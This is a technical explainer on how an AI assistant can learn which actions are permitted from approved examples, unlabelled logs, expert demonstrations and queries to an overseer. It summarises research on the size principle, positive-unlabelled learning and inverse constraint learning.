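
Among the rules that fit the examples, stricter ones gain probability relative to looser ones, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of examples. Cognitive scientists call this effect the size principle and use this formula to model how people generalize.

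To judge a new payment, the assistant gives each rule a starting probability, multiplies it by the value of the formula above and rescales the products so they add up to one. It then adds up the probabilities of the rules that permit the payment. The table shows the results for ten possible limits, from $100 to $1,000 in steps of $100, which start out equally probable.

| Approved payments, all under $100 | Chance that $150 is permitted | Chance that $950 is permitted |
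|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 10% |
| 1 | 66% | 3.4% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 0.1% | One in 10 billion |

The closure of these records is always "up to $100", so it treats $150 and $950 alike. With the size principle, the assistant can tell that $950 is more likely to be forbidden than $150, and each further small approval makes it more confident that both are forbidden.

The size principle is much less useful for finding small exceptions. Suppose one rule lets the firm pay any of a million accounts, and another lets it pay any except one particular account. After 1,000 approvals that don't include this account, the narrower rule is favoured by only 1.001 to 1, because the two rules are almost the same size.

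### The same five payments under other assumptions

The odds of 100,000 to 1 depend on the assumption that the payments are independent, even draws. Other assumptions give very different odds.

| How the five payments arose | Odds in favour of the $100 limit |
|---|---|
| Independent, even draws from the permitted amounts | 100,000 to 1 |
| One draw, a subscription that recurs every month | 10 to 1 |
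| Draws that are even on a logarithmic scale starting at $1 | 7.6 to 1 |
| Approvals from a stream of requests, 98% of them under $100 | 1.1 to 1 |
| An employee picked five small payments on purpose | 1 to 1 |

In the fourth row, nearly all approved payments would be small under either limit, so their smallness is hardly evidence of anything.

A wrong assumption here makes the assistant too cautious, but in other cases it can lead the assistant to do things the rule forbids. Suppose half of all suppliers are known to the firm, and the rule is either "up to $100, to anyone" or "up to $1,000, to known suppliers only". All five approved payments were under $100 and went to known suppliers. If the assistant assumes they were drawn evenly from all permitted payments, it favours the first rule by 5⁵, or 3,125 to 1, because that rule permits a fifth as many payments. It then pays $50 to a stranger,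 which the second rule forbids.

Now suppose 98% of requests are for less than $100, and known and unknown suppliers send the same number of requests of every size. Under the first rule, we would expect half of the approved payments to have gone to unknown suppliers, but none did. The same record now favours the second rule by about 29 to 1, and the second rule forbids paying the stranger.

Taylor considered a learner of this kind in *Learning a concept using only positive examples*. The learner would look for a simple set of good burritos and assume that the training burritos were drawn uniformly at random from that set. Taylor pointed out that if the learner measures the set's size by counting possible arrangements of atoms, a region with few arrangements adds almost nothing to the total. The learner can then include that region with almost no penalty, whether or not its burritos are any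 good. Weighting the arrangements by a general-purpose prior would remove this bias, but Taylor still thought the sampling assumption was too strong.

People seem to use the size principle only loosely. *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction* (Fernbach, 2006) found that people followed it more often when they knew the examples came from the category itself than when the sampling was weaker or unspecified. Even then, they didn't follow it consistently.

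### A log of unlabelled requests

The assistant doesn't have to guess how common small payments are if it has a log of the requests that reach the firm. The log doesn't need to show which requests are permitted. Learning from an unlabelled log like this and a record of approvals is called positive-unlabelled learning.

Suppose 5% of all requests are for consulting fees, and the firm permits them. They then make up at least 5% of approvals, because leaving out forbidden requests can only raise the share of the rest. The chance that 90 random approvals include no consulting fee is below 1%, so if the record has none, the firm probably forbids most of them. Without the log, the assistant couldn't tell whether the firm refuses consulting fees or never gets asked for them.

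A log also solves the earlier problem in which half of all requests were for a fraudster's account. With approvals alone, the assistant could do no better than guess. In a log of 20 requests, about ten would be for the same account. If that account were legitimate, at least half of the 1,000 approvals would be for it too, but none are.

One general method is to label the approvals "permitted" and every request in the log "forbidden", although many of the log's labels will be wrong, and pick the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. Suppose the assistant has 1,000 approvals and a log of 1,000 requests, 80% of which are permitted. Travel is permitted and makes up 8% of requests, so it accounts for about 80 log entries and 100 approvals. A rule that forbids travel disagrees with the 100 correct labels, while a rule that allows it disagrees with only the 80 wrong ones. For a forbidden kind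 of request, every label is "forbidden", so a rule that forbids it disagrees with none of them. With enough data, the rule with the fewest disagreements is therefore close to the true one.

Lee and colleagues credit Denis with starting this line of work in 1998. Denis showed that any class of rules that can be learned from permitted and forbidden examples can also be learned from permitted and unlabelled ones. The log of unlabelled examples also has to be long enough, and Ben-David and colleagues cite lower bounds on how many such a learner needs.

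### When the log comes from somewhere else

Denis's result requires the log to have the same distribution as the requests the assistant will face. Lee and colleagues give examples where this condition doesn't hold. Researchers looking for disease-causing genes take their positive examples from specialized studies and their unlabelled ones from all known genes. A hospital may have confirmed cases from its own patients but unlabelled records from the whole country.

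Suppose the firm borrows a log from a company whose staff travel constantly, so travel makes up 500 of the log's 1,000 entries. The 500 "forbidden" labels on travel now outnumber the 100 travel approvals, so the rule with the fewest disagreements forbids travel.

Lee and colleagues asked how different the log can be from the real requests before learning becomes impossible. Let D\* be the distribution of real requests and D the distribution of the log, which they call the reference distribution. They require that, for every set S of acts,

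D\*(S) ≤ (1/σ) · D(S)^(1/q),

where σ is a known number between 0 and 1, and q is a known number that is at least 1. They call this condition smoothness. When q = 1, no kind of act can be more than 1/σ times as common among real requests as in the log. (This is the same comparison as in Taylor's bits of unnaturalness.) Larger values of q allow acts that are rare in the log to be much more common in reality.

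The log may contain any amount of irrelevant material, as long as σ reflects it. If half of its entries come from the firm's own requests and half from an unrelated source, the condition holds with σ = ½ and q = 1. The condition fails if some kind of act occurs among real requests but never in the log.

Lee and colleagues prove that, under this condition, every class of finite VC dimension is learnable from positive examples and the log. This includes rules bounded by a straight line, which can't be learned from approvals alone. If d is the VC dimension, ε the acceptable share of wrong decisions and δ the acceptable chance of failure, the number of approvals and the number of log entries needed are each of order

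(d + log(1/δ)) / (εσ)^(2q),

up to logarithmic factors. Halving ε multiplies this by 4 when q = 1 and by 16 when q = 2. For a 5% error with σ = ½ and q = 1, the factor 1/(εσ)² is 1,600.

Suppose q = 1 and no kind of act is more than 1/σ times as common in the log as it is among real requests. Then the number of examples needed grows only like 1/ε, which is the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. The second condition fails if the log contains even one kind of act that never occurs among real requests.

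### Removing the log's forbidden requests in rounds

The assistant still can't pick just any rule that fits the approvals, because "pay anything" fits them. A common remedy in practice is to pick, from the rules that allow every approval, the one that permits the fewest entries in the log. Lee and colleagues call this pessimistic empirical risk minimization. It resembles Yudkowsky's idea of penalizing a rule for the share of inputs it accepts, but here the rule must allow every approval, so no one has to choose a weight for the penalty. This requirement also keeps the borrowed log from making the assistant forbid travel, since the firm has approved travel.

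Using this method once isn't always enough, as an example adapted from Lee and colleagues shows. Suppose every candidate rule is either "at least $a" or "at most $b". The approvals are spread evenly from $100 to $300, and the log evenly from $0 to $400. Two situations fit these data:

- The firm requires at least $100, and real requests range from $0 to $300.
- The firm allows at most $300, and real requests range from $100 to $400.

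Any candidate that permits all the approvals also permits everything below $100 or everything above $300. In one of the two situations, it wrongly permits a third of all requests.

The solution is to repeat the method and combine the resulting rules. In the first round, the assistant might pick "at least $100", which excludes the quarter of the log below $100. It deletes those entries and picks again, this time choosing "at most $300" because that excludes the most of the remaining entries. The assistant then allows only payments that satisfy both rules, those from $100 to $300, and makes no mistakes in either situation. The combined rule isn't one of the candidates, and Lee and colleagues show that a learner restricted to the candidates can't succeed in general, even under smoothness.

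The full procedure uses 1/(σε)^q rounds, or 40 when σ = ½, ε = 5% and q = 1. Each rule it picks allows every approved request on record, so with enough approvals, each rule probably misses at most about 1 in 1,600 permitted requests. Together, 40 such rules miss at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%.

To bound the false permissions, consider how much of the log each round removes. No round can remove more than the one before it, because the assistant would then have picked that rule in the earlier round. The 40 rounds remove separate parts of the log, so the last removes at most 1/40 of it. The firm's actual rule was also a candidate in that round, since it allows every approval, so it can't have excluded more than 1/40 of the log either. Forbidden requests that survive all the rounds therefore make up at most 2.5% of the log. By smoothness, they make up at most twice that share of real requests, which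 is 5%. (Starting with a smaller ε brings the total error below 5%.)

The closure also allows only what several rules all permit, but it uses every rule that fits, so in the earlier example of payments on a circle it cuts off every gap between neighbouring approvals. The 40-round procedure makes at most 40 cuts, so it loses very little when there are enough approvals.

If the firm has several logs and doesn't know which one satisfies the smoothness condition, it can run the procedure on each and allow only what all the results permit. The result from the suitable log limits the false permissions. The other results can't wrongly forbid much, because each must still allow all the approvals.

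Finding the best rule in each round can take a lot of computing time. Lee and colleagues give a faster version for classes that polynomials approximate well, but it also requires a known lower bound on the share of requests that are permitted. Its running time still typically grows exponentially as ε shrinks.

### A small error is not a safe rule

With probability at least 1 − δ, the theorem limits the combined share of false permissions and false prohibitions among real requests to ε. With ε = 5%, an assistant could wrongly permit 500 of 10,000 requests and still meet the guarantee. The closure would make no false permissions, but it would be nearly useless for many of these classes.

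The guarantee is also weak for acts that rarely or never come up. Suppose the candidate rules are ranges of amounts, and neither the approvals nor the log contains anything above $500. The ranges "$20 to $500" and "$20 to $5 million" then exclude the same entries in the log, so the procedure may pick either. The choice doesn't matter for ordinary requests, but it matters a lot if the assistant looks for the largest payment it can make or a fraudster sends a new kind of invoice.

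The firm could break such ties in favour of the narrower rule, or add made-up requests for large amounts to the log. The smoothness condition allows such additions, but if half of the new log is made up, σ is halved, and when q = 1 the number of examples needed rises fourfold. The proof then also limits false permissions among the made-up requests. But the firm has to think of the kinds of request to add, much as Yudkowsky's trainers had to think of each poison.

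The theorem is therefore most useful for a system that sorts a steady stream of requests, where an occasional mistake is acceptable. It is much less suitable for an agent that chooses its own actions, since those can differ greatly from the requests in the log.

### Examples from a teacher

Examples can also come from someone who wants the learner to understand the rule. Psychologists call this pedagogical sampling, and they model the teacher as knowing the rule and choosing the most informative examples. The learner can then also draw conclusions from what a helpful teacher leaves out.

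Nichols and Gaus (2018), in *Unspoken Rules*, predicted that people taught prohibitions would infer the principle of natural liberty, under which anything not expressly forbidden is permitted. They predicted that people taught permissions would instead infer the principle of residual prohibition, under which anything not expressly permitted is forbidden. They confirmed both predictions in several experiments.

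Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, repeated the basic experiment with 80 adults. Participants read about a farm with red, blue, yellow and green barns, where an older mouse teaches the others the rules. The rule book "has only two rules", one about the red barn and one about the yellow. Half the participants read that mice are allowed to visit these two barns, and half read that mice must not. They all then rated, from 1 to 6, how permissible and how forbidden it was for a mouse called Marky to visit the green barn. Another 40 adults read that mice must visit the red and yellow barns.

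| Rules about the red and yellow barns | Green barn permissible (1–6) | Green barn forbidden (1–6) |
|---|---|---|
| Mice are allowed to visit | 1.93 | 5.02 |
| Mice must not visit | 5.74 | 1.52 |
| Mice must visit | 4.02 | 2.68 |

No rule mentioned the green barn, so the large difference between the first two rows comes from what people assumed about the rule book. A participant in an earlier series, reported in Gaus and Nichols's *Moral Learning in the Open Society* (2017), explained that "if the Green barn was off limits, there would be a rule".

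The two inferences aren't equally strong. In Gaus and Nichols's first two studies, with 114 and 49 people, those taught prohibitions reliably inferred liberty, while the answers of those taught permissions did not differ significantly from chance. In a later study with 93 people, those who learned one rule of each kind answered more like those taught only prohibitions. Nichols and Gaus also found a bias towards liberty after mixed teaching. People were less inclined to infer liberty when the act might be harmful.

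Stegall and colleagues also tested 103 children aged 4 to 6. Of those taught prohibitions, 25 of 35 said that the green barn was okay. Of those taught permissions, 23 of 34 said that it was not okay, a majority just short of statistical significance. Of those taught obligations, 23 of 33 said that it was not okay. Here the children differed from the adults, who leaned slightly the other way.

Gaus and Nichols argue that natural liberty suits open societies, because people constantly meet new circumstances and need to be free to explore them. The argument is weaker for an assistant that moves money, since one bad experiment can be expensive.

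If the firm gives an assistant a list of permitted suppliers and says that the list is complete, the assistant can reason as the participants did and conclude that any supplier not on the list is forbidden. It can't conclude this from an ordinary payments record, where a supplier may be missing only because it never sent an invoice.

A helpful teacher can also make the closure much larger without weakening its guarantee. If the firm's rule is a box on the chart, an employee who knows the rule can show the assistant two permitted payments at opposite corners, one cent after 2 days and $500 after 30 days. The smallest box that contains both is the whole permitted set. With randomly chosen approvals, the assistant might need a few hundred to be confident of covering 95% of that set. This works even if the assistant doesn't know that the employee chose the two payments to be helpful. If it does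 know, it can also conclude that everything outside the box is forbidden.

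## What do the acts that experts avoid reveal?

Suppose the firm's bookkeeper has never bought paper from supplier A. The firm may forbid it, but A may also charge more than the others, not deliver to the town, or be unknown to the bookkeeper. An expert might never do something because it is forbidden, useless or unavailable, or because the expert never thought of it, and the record looks the same in all four cases.

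An assistant that knows what the expert wanted can sometimes tell why the expert avoided an act. Suppose the bookkeeper wants the lowest price and knows that supplier A delivers and charges $40, but still pays supplier B $50 for the same paper. The assistant can then infer that the bookkeeper was not free to buy from A, because otherwise the bookkeeper would have done so.

Let c(x) measure how badly act x serves the expert's own goal, and let x\* be the act the expert chose. If the expert always picks the permitted act with the lowest c, then any available act x with c(x) < c(x\*) must be forbidden. The assistant therefore gets examples of forbidden acts from a record that contains only permitted ones.

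Such examples can be very valuable. If the firm will pay every supplier except perhaps one, the assistant can never identify the exception from approvals alone. Once it sees the single purchase from B, it can identify the exception and safely pay everyone else.

### Two detours on a small board

Suppose a robot moves on a three-by-three grid and can step to any neighbouring square. A straight step has length 1 and a diagonal step about 1.41. An expert wants the shortest route from the middle square on the left to the middle square on the right, and goes through the top middle square, a distance of 2.83. The only shorter route goes straight through the centre and has length 2, so the centre must be forbidden.

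Before the demonstration, there are 2⁹ = 512 possible maps of permitted and forbidden squares. The route shows that three squares are permitted, which leaves 64 maps. The detour shows that the centre is forbidden, which leaves 32.

On a board with a fourth column, the straight route crosses two squares between the start and the goal and is 3 units long, but the expert takes a route along the top row that is 3.83 units long. At least one of the two squares must be forbidden, but the detour doesn't show which. A second trip that starts just above one of these squares and ends just below it could show whether that square is forbidden.

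### Searching for the cheaper routes

The method goes back to *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018). The learner is given the expert's goal and how the robot moves, but not where the obstacles are. For each demonstration, it generates random routes that the robot could have followed and that score better on the expert's goal. It then searches for maps where every square on a demonstrated route is permitted and each of these better routes contains at least one forbidden square.

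To find out which squares are certainly forbidden, the learner assumes that a square is permitted and checks whether any map still fits. If none does, the square is forbidden. A long route gives little information, because any square along it could be the forbidden one, so the learner also changes only a short piece of the expert's route at a time. If the changed route is better than the expert's and differs from it in a single square, that square must be forbidden.

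Chou and colleagues tested the idea on a board of 25 squares with a U-shaped obstacle.

| Demonstrations | Maps that fit the routes taken | Maps that also explain the shorter routes not taken |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33,554,432 | 33,554,432 |
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The last three maps disagree about two squares, at least one of which is forbidden. More trips wouldn't show which map is right, because every shortcut that passes through one of these squares also passes through the other.

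They also proved that the learner can be certain a position is forbidden only if it lies within one time step's movement of an obstacle's edge. For a robot that moves at most 10 cm per time step, that means within 10 cm. To prove that a position is forbidden, the learner needs a better route than the expert's on which every other position is permitted. A route deeper into the obstacle has to pass through other forbidden positions first, and any of those could be the reason the expert avoided it.

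If the learner finds the whole edge of a forbidden area, it doesn't need to learn about the inside, since the robot can't get there without crossing the edge. But the learner may not find the whole edge. If the goal is the shortest route, an expert who drives straight past a wall reveals nothing about it, because the straight route would be the shortest even if the wall weren't there.

The learner can infer more if it knows the obstacle's shape. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) assumes that a given number of boxes can describe the forbidden region. The learner can then prove that some places no demonstration visited are permitted or forbidden. This guarantee fails if the real region needs more boxes than the learner assumes. Assuming too many boxes is safe, but the learner may then be able to prove very little. The demonstrations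 can't reveal an upper limit on the number of boxes, because some obstacles may never have got in an expert's way.

### Which rule makes the detours least surprising?

Real experts don't always choose the best route. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) therefore looks for the rules that make the observed behaviour most likely. It uses the maximum-entropy model, in which better routes are more probable but worse ones remain possible. In this model, a route with total reward R has a probability proportional to e^R (*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, 2026). Under a rule, forbidden routes have probability zero, and all the probability is divided among the permitted ones.

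If all permitted routes are equally good, this is the size principle again. If some are better than others, a rule gains the most support by forbidding routes that the expert would probably have taken without it.

Suppose the direct road to work takes 10 minutes, and the north and south roads take 12 each. The reward is minus the number of minutes. An expert makes five trips, all by the north road.

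| Roads that the rule forbids | Chance that all five trips use the north road |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 73,000 |
| South | 1 in 42,000 |
| Direct | 1 in 32 |
| Direct and south | Certain |

The record is about 2,280 times more likely if we assume the direct road is forbidden. It becomes another 32 times more likely if we assume the south road is forbidden too, although the expert may have had no reason to take that road. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, warn that constraints inferred from a single task tend to forbid everything the expert didn't do.

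According to *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Scobee and Sastry's algorithm starts with nothing forbidden and adds one constraint at a time, choosing whichever raises the likelihood most. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a penalty on the number of constraints, with an adjustable weight. Forbidding the direct road raises the log-likelihood by 7.7 and forbidding the south road raises it by 3.5, so a penalty of 5 per forbidden road leaves only the direct road forbidden, while a penalty of 2 leaves both forbidden. Somebody has to choose the weight, as in Yudkowsky's *Open-Category Classification*.

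Kim and colleagues use several tasks instead. If another expert takes the south road to a different destination, the learner knows that the road is open. But identifying a rule completely can take many experts. Their sufficient condition is to have as many different expert policies as there are combinations of situation and action, all from experts who could have done better without the rule. With 100 positions and four moves, that means 400 policies.

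All these methods take the expert's goal as given. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that different combinations of goal and rule can produce the same behaviour. For example, an expert may avoid the direct road because it is closed or because they don't want to pay a toll.

### When the experts' goals are unknown

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that works when the experts' goals are unknown. The method, CoCoRL (Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning), learns from experts who follow the same rules but have different goals, such as drivers going to different places.

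The rules in CoCoRL limit averages, not single acts. Suppose the firm's rule is "urgent payments plus twice the payments to new suppliers, at most 14 a week on average". The assistant doesn't know the weights, the limit or even how many such rules there are. One clerk averages 6 urgent payments and 2 to new suppliers, and another averages 2 and 6. An assistant that behaves like the first clerk half the time and like the second the other half will average 4 and 4. Its weighted sum is 12, halfway between the clerks' sums of 10 and 14. Whatever the weights are, this assistant will stay within any limit that both clerks respect.

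CoCoRL therefore allows any behaviour whose averages lie in the convex hull of the demonstrated averages. In symbols, let f(π) be the list of averages that a way of behaving π produces, and let each rule have the form φ · f(π) ≤ ξ, with unknown weights φ and an unknown limit ξ. If f(π) is a mixture of the demonstrated averages f(πᵢ), with shares λᵢ that add up to one, then

φ · f(π) = Σ λᵢ φ · f(πᵢ) ≤ Σ λᵢ ξ = ξ.

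The proof doesn't mention anybody's goal, so it also holds for experts who are bad at their jobs, provided they follow the rules.

Some collection of rules of this form describes the hull exactly, because the hull has flat sides. So the hull is the closure for this kind of rule, and no larger set is safe.

Because the rules limit averages, an assistant can satisfy them and still occasionally do serious harm. In the driving tests below, the rules let a car exceed the speed limit in up to 20% of time steps and collide in up to 5%. The proof also assumes that the learner knows each expert's averages exactly. If it estimates them from recorded runs, it can guarantee only that any excess over the limits is probably small. Lindner and colleagues describe a stricter version that accounts for this uncertainty, but with few runs it may permit nothing.

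### Learning a region from its corners

Safe regions built from examples can be tiny, and a convex hull of random examples grows very slowly when there are many features. Lindner and colleagues get around this by assuming that each expert does as well as the rules allow. If each goal is also a weighted sum of the same averages, the best behaviour lies at a corner of the permitted set. When the examples show those corners, the learner doesn't need more examples to fill the region between them.

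Suppose the permitted set has N corners, and future goals come from the same distribution as the experts' goals. The chance that the assistant does worse than the best permitted behaviour on a new goal is at most δ once the number of demonstrations reaches

ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − δ/N).

With δ = 5%, this is about 350 demonstrations for a rectangle, which has 4 corners, and about 203,000 for a box with ten features, which has 1,024 corners. A sharper calculation gives much smaller numbers. The assistant loses out only if the new goal's corner is missing from all k demonstrations. For a corner that suits a share p of goals, this happens with probability p(1 − p)ᵏ, which is at most about 1/(2.7k). Adding these probabilities over all the corners shows that about 30 demonstrations are enough for the rectangle and 7,500 for the box.

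Other shapes can have far more corners than a box. With n limits on d features, the number of corners can grow like n^(d/2). For experts who only tend to prefer better behaviour, the bound on the number of demonstrations also grows exponentially with the number of features. With too few demonstrations, the assistant stays safe but achieves less.

Good experts can also reveal what is forbidden, even if nobody knows their goals. Suppose one manager always spends $100 a month on advertising and another always spends $500. Each has a goal that rises or falls steadily with spending, and each does as well as the rules allow. The second manager must prefer more spending, because otherwise $100 would have been better. Anything above $500 would have been even better, so it must be forbidden. By the same reasoning, anything below $100 is forbidden too. Lindner and colleagues prove more generally that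 certain regions beyond each corner must be forbidden, while the learner remains uncertain about the rest.

### Why learning the goal is not enough

Another approach, called inverse reinforcement learning, is to infer a goal that explains the expert's behaviour and then pursue that goal. Lindner and colleagues prove that this can be unsafe, using an example with only two actions.

Suppose the rules limit each of two suppliers to half of the firm's orders, so the firm must split its orders evenly. A learner that doesn't know the rules looks for a reward that makes an even split optimal. The reward must be the same for orders from either supplier, because otherwise the best plan would be to order everything from the better one. But then ordering everything from the first supplier is also optimal, and that breaks a rule.

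Adding a fixed penalty to known goals doesn't solve this. Suppose one clerk likes suppliers A and B equally and another prefers B, but the rules make both clerks split their orders evenly. The penalty must be the same for both suppliers to explain the first clerk's orders, but larger for B to explain the second clerk's. Kim and colleagues avoid this contradiction by giving the penalty a different weight for each task.

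### Gridworlds and a road junction

Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL on 100 randomly generated boards. Each board had 100 squares, with 20 goal squares and 10 squares that the robot could visit only a limited number of times. CoCoRL always found safe behaviour, and it approached the best permitted score as it received more demonstrations. None of the three methods based on inverse reinforcement learning was safe, even when the learner knew the experts' goals.

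A simple imitator that replayed whichever demonstration scored best on the new goal did exactly as well as CoCoRL on the same boards, because the best behaviour in the hull was always one of the demonstrations. Kim and colleagues make the same criticism in general terms, arguing that CoCoRL replays past behaviour and so may do very badly on a new task.

The difference appeared in the test, where the robot always moved as intended. During the demonstrations, it had made a random move 20% of the time. The imitator's copied actions now led it to visit the limited squares too often. CoCoRL had learned limits on the visits themselves, so it could choose new actions that respected them.

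The second test used a simulated four-way junction. The rules limited how often a car could speed, come too close to another car, collide or leave the road. With about 200 demonstrations, CoCoRL drove safely and well. When CoCoRL couldn't find a safe plan, the car stopped before the junction and scored zero. The methods based on inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes, but broke the speed limit and came too close to other cars.

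CoCoRL also learned to drive straight from demonstrations that only turned left or right. This worked because the researchers built the hull from the four kinds of bad event and left out the direction of travel. If they had included direction, driving straight would have fallen outside the hull, since no expert had done it. So CoCoRL's ability to go beyond past behaviour depends on which features people leave out of the hull.

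### Imagined behaviour in place of violations

The most recent work again assumes that the goal is known, but the learner no longer has to be given a model of how the machine moves. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, October 2026) presented a method called Counterfactual KKT. It first learns to predict the machine's movements from the expert's safe runs. Then it takes a short stretch of a run, changes the actions at random and predicts what would have happened. If the predicted result scores better than the expert's, the method treats it as an example of forbidden behaviour.

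A short stretch can score well by leaving the machine in a bad position, such as about to fall over. The method therefore adds to the score an estimate of how much the machine could still achieve from where the stretch ends. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the expert is optimal and the predictions and estimates are exact, any stretch that scores better than the expert's must break the rule somewhere.

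KKT stands for Karush, Kuhn and Tucker, whose conditions describe the best permitted solution to a problem. They imply that if a small change would improve the expert's score, a constraint must rule out that change. The method trains a neural network to satisfy a simplified version of these conditions on the expert's runs and to mark the imagined stretches as forbidden.

Both parts were necessary. The table shows what share of a mixed set of movements each version of the learned rule permits for five simulated walking and running robots.

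| Robot and rule | Actually permitted | KKT conditions only | Imagined stretches only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 77% | 99% | 0% | 68% |
| Ant, limit on joint speeds | 63% | 89% | 0% | 53% |
| Hopper, limit on foot angle | 45% | 59% | 0% | 24% |
| Half-cheetah, limit on position | 51% | 39% | 0% | 36% |
| Walker, speed limit | 26% | 69% | 0% | 20% |

Training the network only on the imagined stretches gives it no examples of what to permit, so it forbids everything. When trained only on the expert's runs, it is mostly too permissive, which is the usual problem with positive examples.

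The combined method reduced violations by 35% to 97% compared with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from runs that may break the rules. In four simulated mazes, the robot broke the rule in 4% to 9% of time steps, compared with 14% to 21% for ICSDICE. These improvements are large, but they don't guarantee safety, since the best of the five robots broke its rule in about 0.3% of steps and the worst in 7.4%. The claim to need no unsafe data applies only to learning the rule. To train the robots afterwards, Zhang and colleagues used a mixed set of runs, after removing the movements that the learned rule classified as forbidden.

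### Forty demonstrations by people

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, February 2026) presents SafeQIL, which trains a classifier to tell situations in the human demonstrations from those the agent gets into by itself, much as positive-unlabelled learning compares approvals with a log. SafeQIL doesn't try to work out the rule. In unfamiliar situations, the agent receives a penalty instead of the task's reward. The training also discourages the agent from expecting more from an unfamiliar situation than from the most similar one in the demonstrations.

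People recorded 40 demonstrations for each of four tasks by steering with a keyboard. The cost in the table measures how much the agent violated the constraints in an average run.

| Task | Cost without constraints | Cost with SafeQIL | Reward without constraints | Reward with SafeQIL | Human reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among hazards | 49 | 34 | 27.5 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Circle within boundaries | 392 | 29 | 58.8 | 27.1 | 24.3 |
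| Press buttons | 299 | 70 | 19.5 | −3.8 | 14.1 |
| Push an object | 245 | 57 | 1.5 | −0.6 | 7.5 |

People committed no violations in any task. SafeQIL reduced violations by 30% to 92% but gave up much of the reward. On three of the four tasks, people were both safer and more successful than SafeQIL. SafeQIL learns by acting in the simulator, so it commits violations while it trains. VICRL, an older method that infers the constraints, was safer than SafeQIL on the circling task, with a violation cost of 5, but its reward fell to −14 on the button task.

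### Clumsy experts and misjudged goals

Inferring a prohibition from a forgone advantage fails if the expert had some other reason for not taking the better option. If the bookkeeper bought from B because nobody had noticed A's lower price, the assistant wrongly concludes that A is forbidden. This mistake costs the firm $10 per order but does no other immediate harm.

Zhang and colleagues report a result that fits this pattern. In one test, the learner was given the form of the rule and had to find only how far back a simulated ant could go. The true limit was −3, but the method put it at −2.05, so it would have ruled out permitted positions. The expert's run in this test also satisfied the conditions for optimality less well than those in the other tests. For a simulated half-cheetah with the same true limit, the method found −2.98.

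But if the assistant wrongly concludes that one supplier is forbidden, it may also conclude that a forbidden supplier is allowed. Suppose it knows that the firm forbids exactly one supplier, and the bookkeeper fails to buy from supplier A because of an oversight. The same reasoning that made one avoided purchase so informative now leads the assistant to conclude that A is forbidden and every other supplier is safe. It may then pay the supplier the firm actually forbids, who is a fraudster.

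One precaution is to ignore small advantages. If an expert's costs are never more than 25% above the best possible, the assistant should infer a prohibition only when an alternative costs less than the expert's choice divided by 1.25. For the $50 purchase that threshold is exactly $40, so the assistant can't infer from A's price that A is forbidden. Chou and colleagues used recordings of people steering a simulated car, and treated routes with a cost more than 10% below the driver's as certainly forbidden and routes with a smaller advantage as less likely to be forbidden. The resulting map had the largest error in their experiments. Kim and colleagues aim for a more modest guarantee, which also holds for imperfect experts. Their learner should score at least as well as the expert and, with enough training, break the rule hardly more than the expert does.

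An assistant that misjudges the expert's goal can infer a rule that doesn't exist or miss one that does. If the bookkeeper cares about quality and A's paper is poor, an assistant that assumes only price matters will wrongly treat A as forbidden. If the firm does forbid A but the assistant believes the bookkeeper dislikes A's paper, it has no reason to infer a rule, and may buy from A when it has to find the cheapest supplier.

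Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when the learner has to estimate the goal. They replaced the known reward with a neural network trained on the reward's values. In a second version, they also trained the network to match how the reward changes when the robot's state or action changes slightly. The table shows violations per 1,000 steps.

| Robot and rule | Known goal | Network trained on values | Network trained on values and changes |
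|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 2.8 | 7.1 | 2.3 |
| Ant, limit on joint speeds | 15.3 | 89.4 | 67.0 |
| Hopper, limit on foot angle | 17.6 | 65.1 | 37.3 |
| Half-cheetah, limit on position | 54.3 | 133.5 | 51.1 |
| Walker, speed limit | 74.3 | 138.0 | 100.2 |

Violations rose on every robot with the first network, by a factor of about two to six. The second network did better, but training it requires knowing how the true reward changes, which an observer of human experts usually wouldn't know.

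Even a perfect expert with a known goal doesn't reveal whether acts that wouldn't have helped are forbidden. A cook who wants to make a cheap, tasty burrito has no use for ricin, so leaving it out doesn't show that it's forbidden. Whether a learner forbids it depends on the learner's default. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm starts with everything permitted, so it forbids ricin only if a ban would help explain the cook's behaviour. CoCoRL starts with everything forbidden, so it allows no ricin if the amount of ricin is among its features.

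## How much does being able to ask add?

An assistant that can ask an overseer doesn't have to rely on a default for acts the experts never performed. For example, the $470 invoice is larger than any payment on record, so the assistant can ask an employee whether it may pay the invoice after 12 days. If the employee says no, the assistant gets an example of a forbidden payment without paying any money. Learning theorists call a question about one act a membership query.

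The assistant can learn more from a question than from an example because it chooses the question. Suppose the firm's only rule is an upper limit on payments of at most $10,000, and it has approved a payment of $450. The assistant asks about $5,225, halfway between the two. If the answer is "no", it asks about the midpoint between $450 and $5,225, and so on. Each answer halves the range, so the assistant can find the limit to the cent in 20 questions. But this method requires the assistant to choose each question based on the earlier answers. If it had to submit all its questions in advance, it would have to ask about nearly every one of the 955,000 possible amounts.

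### Valiant's examples and questions

In Valiant's original model, from *A theory of the learnable*, the learner receives random positive examples and may also ask membership queries. It must still make no false permissions and few false prohibitions. Valiant suggested that a human expert, a database of past observations or a deduction system might answer the queries.

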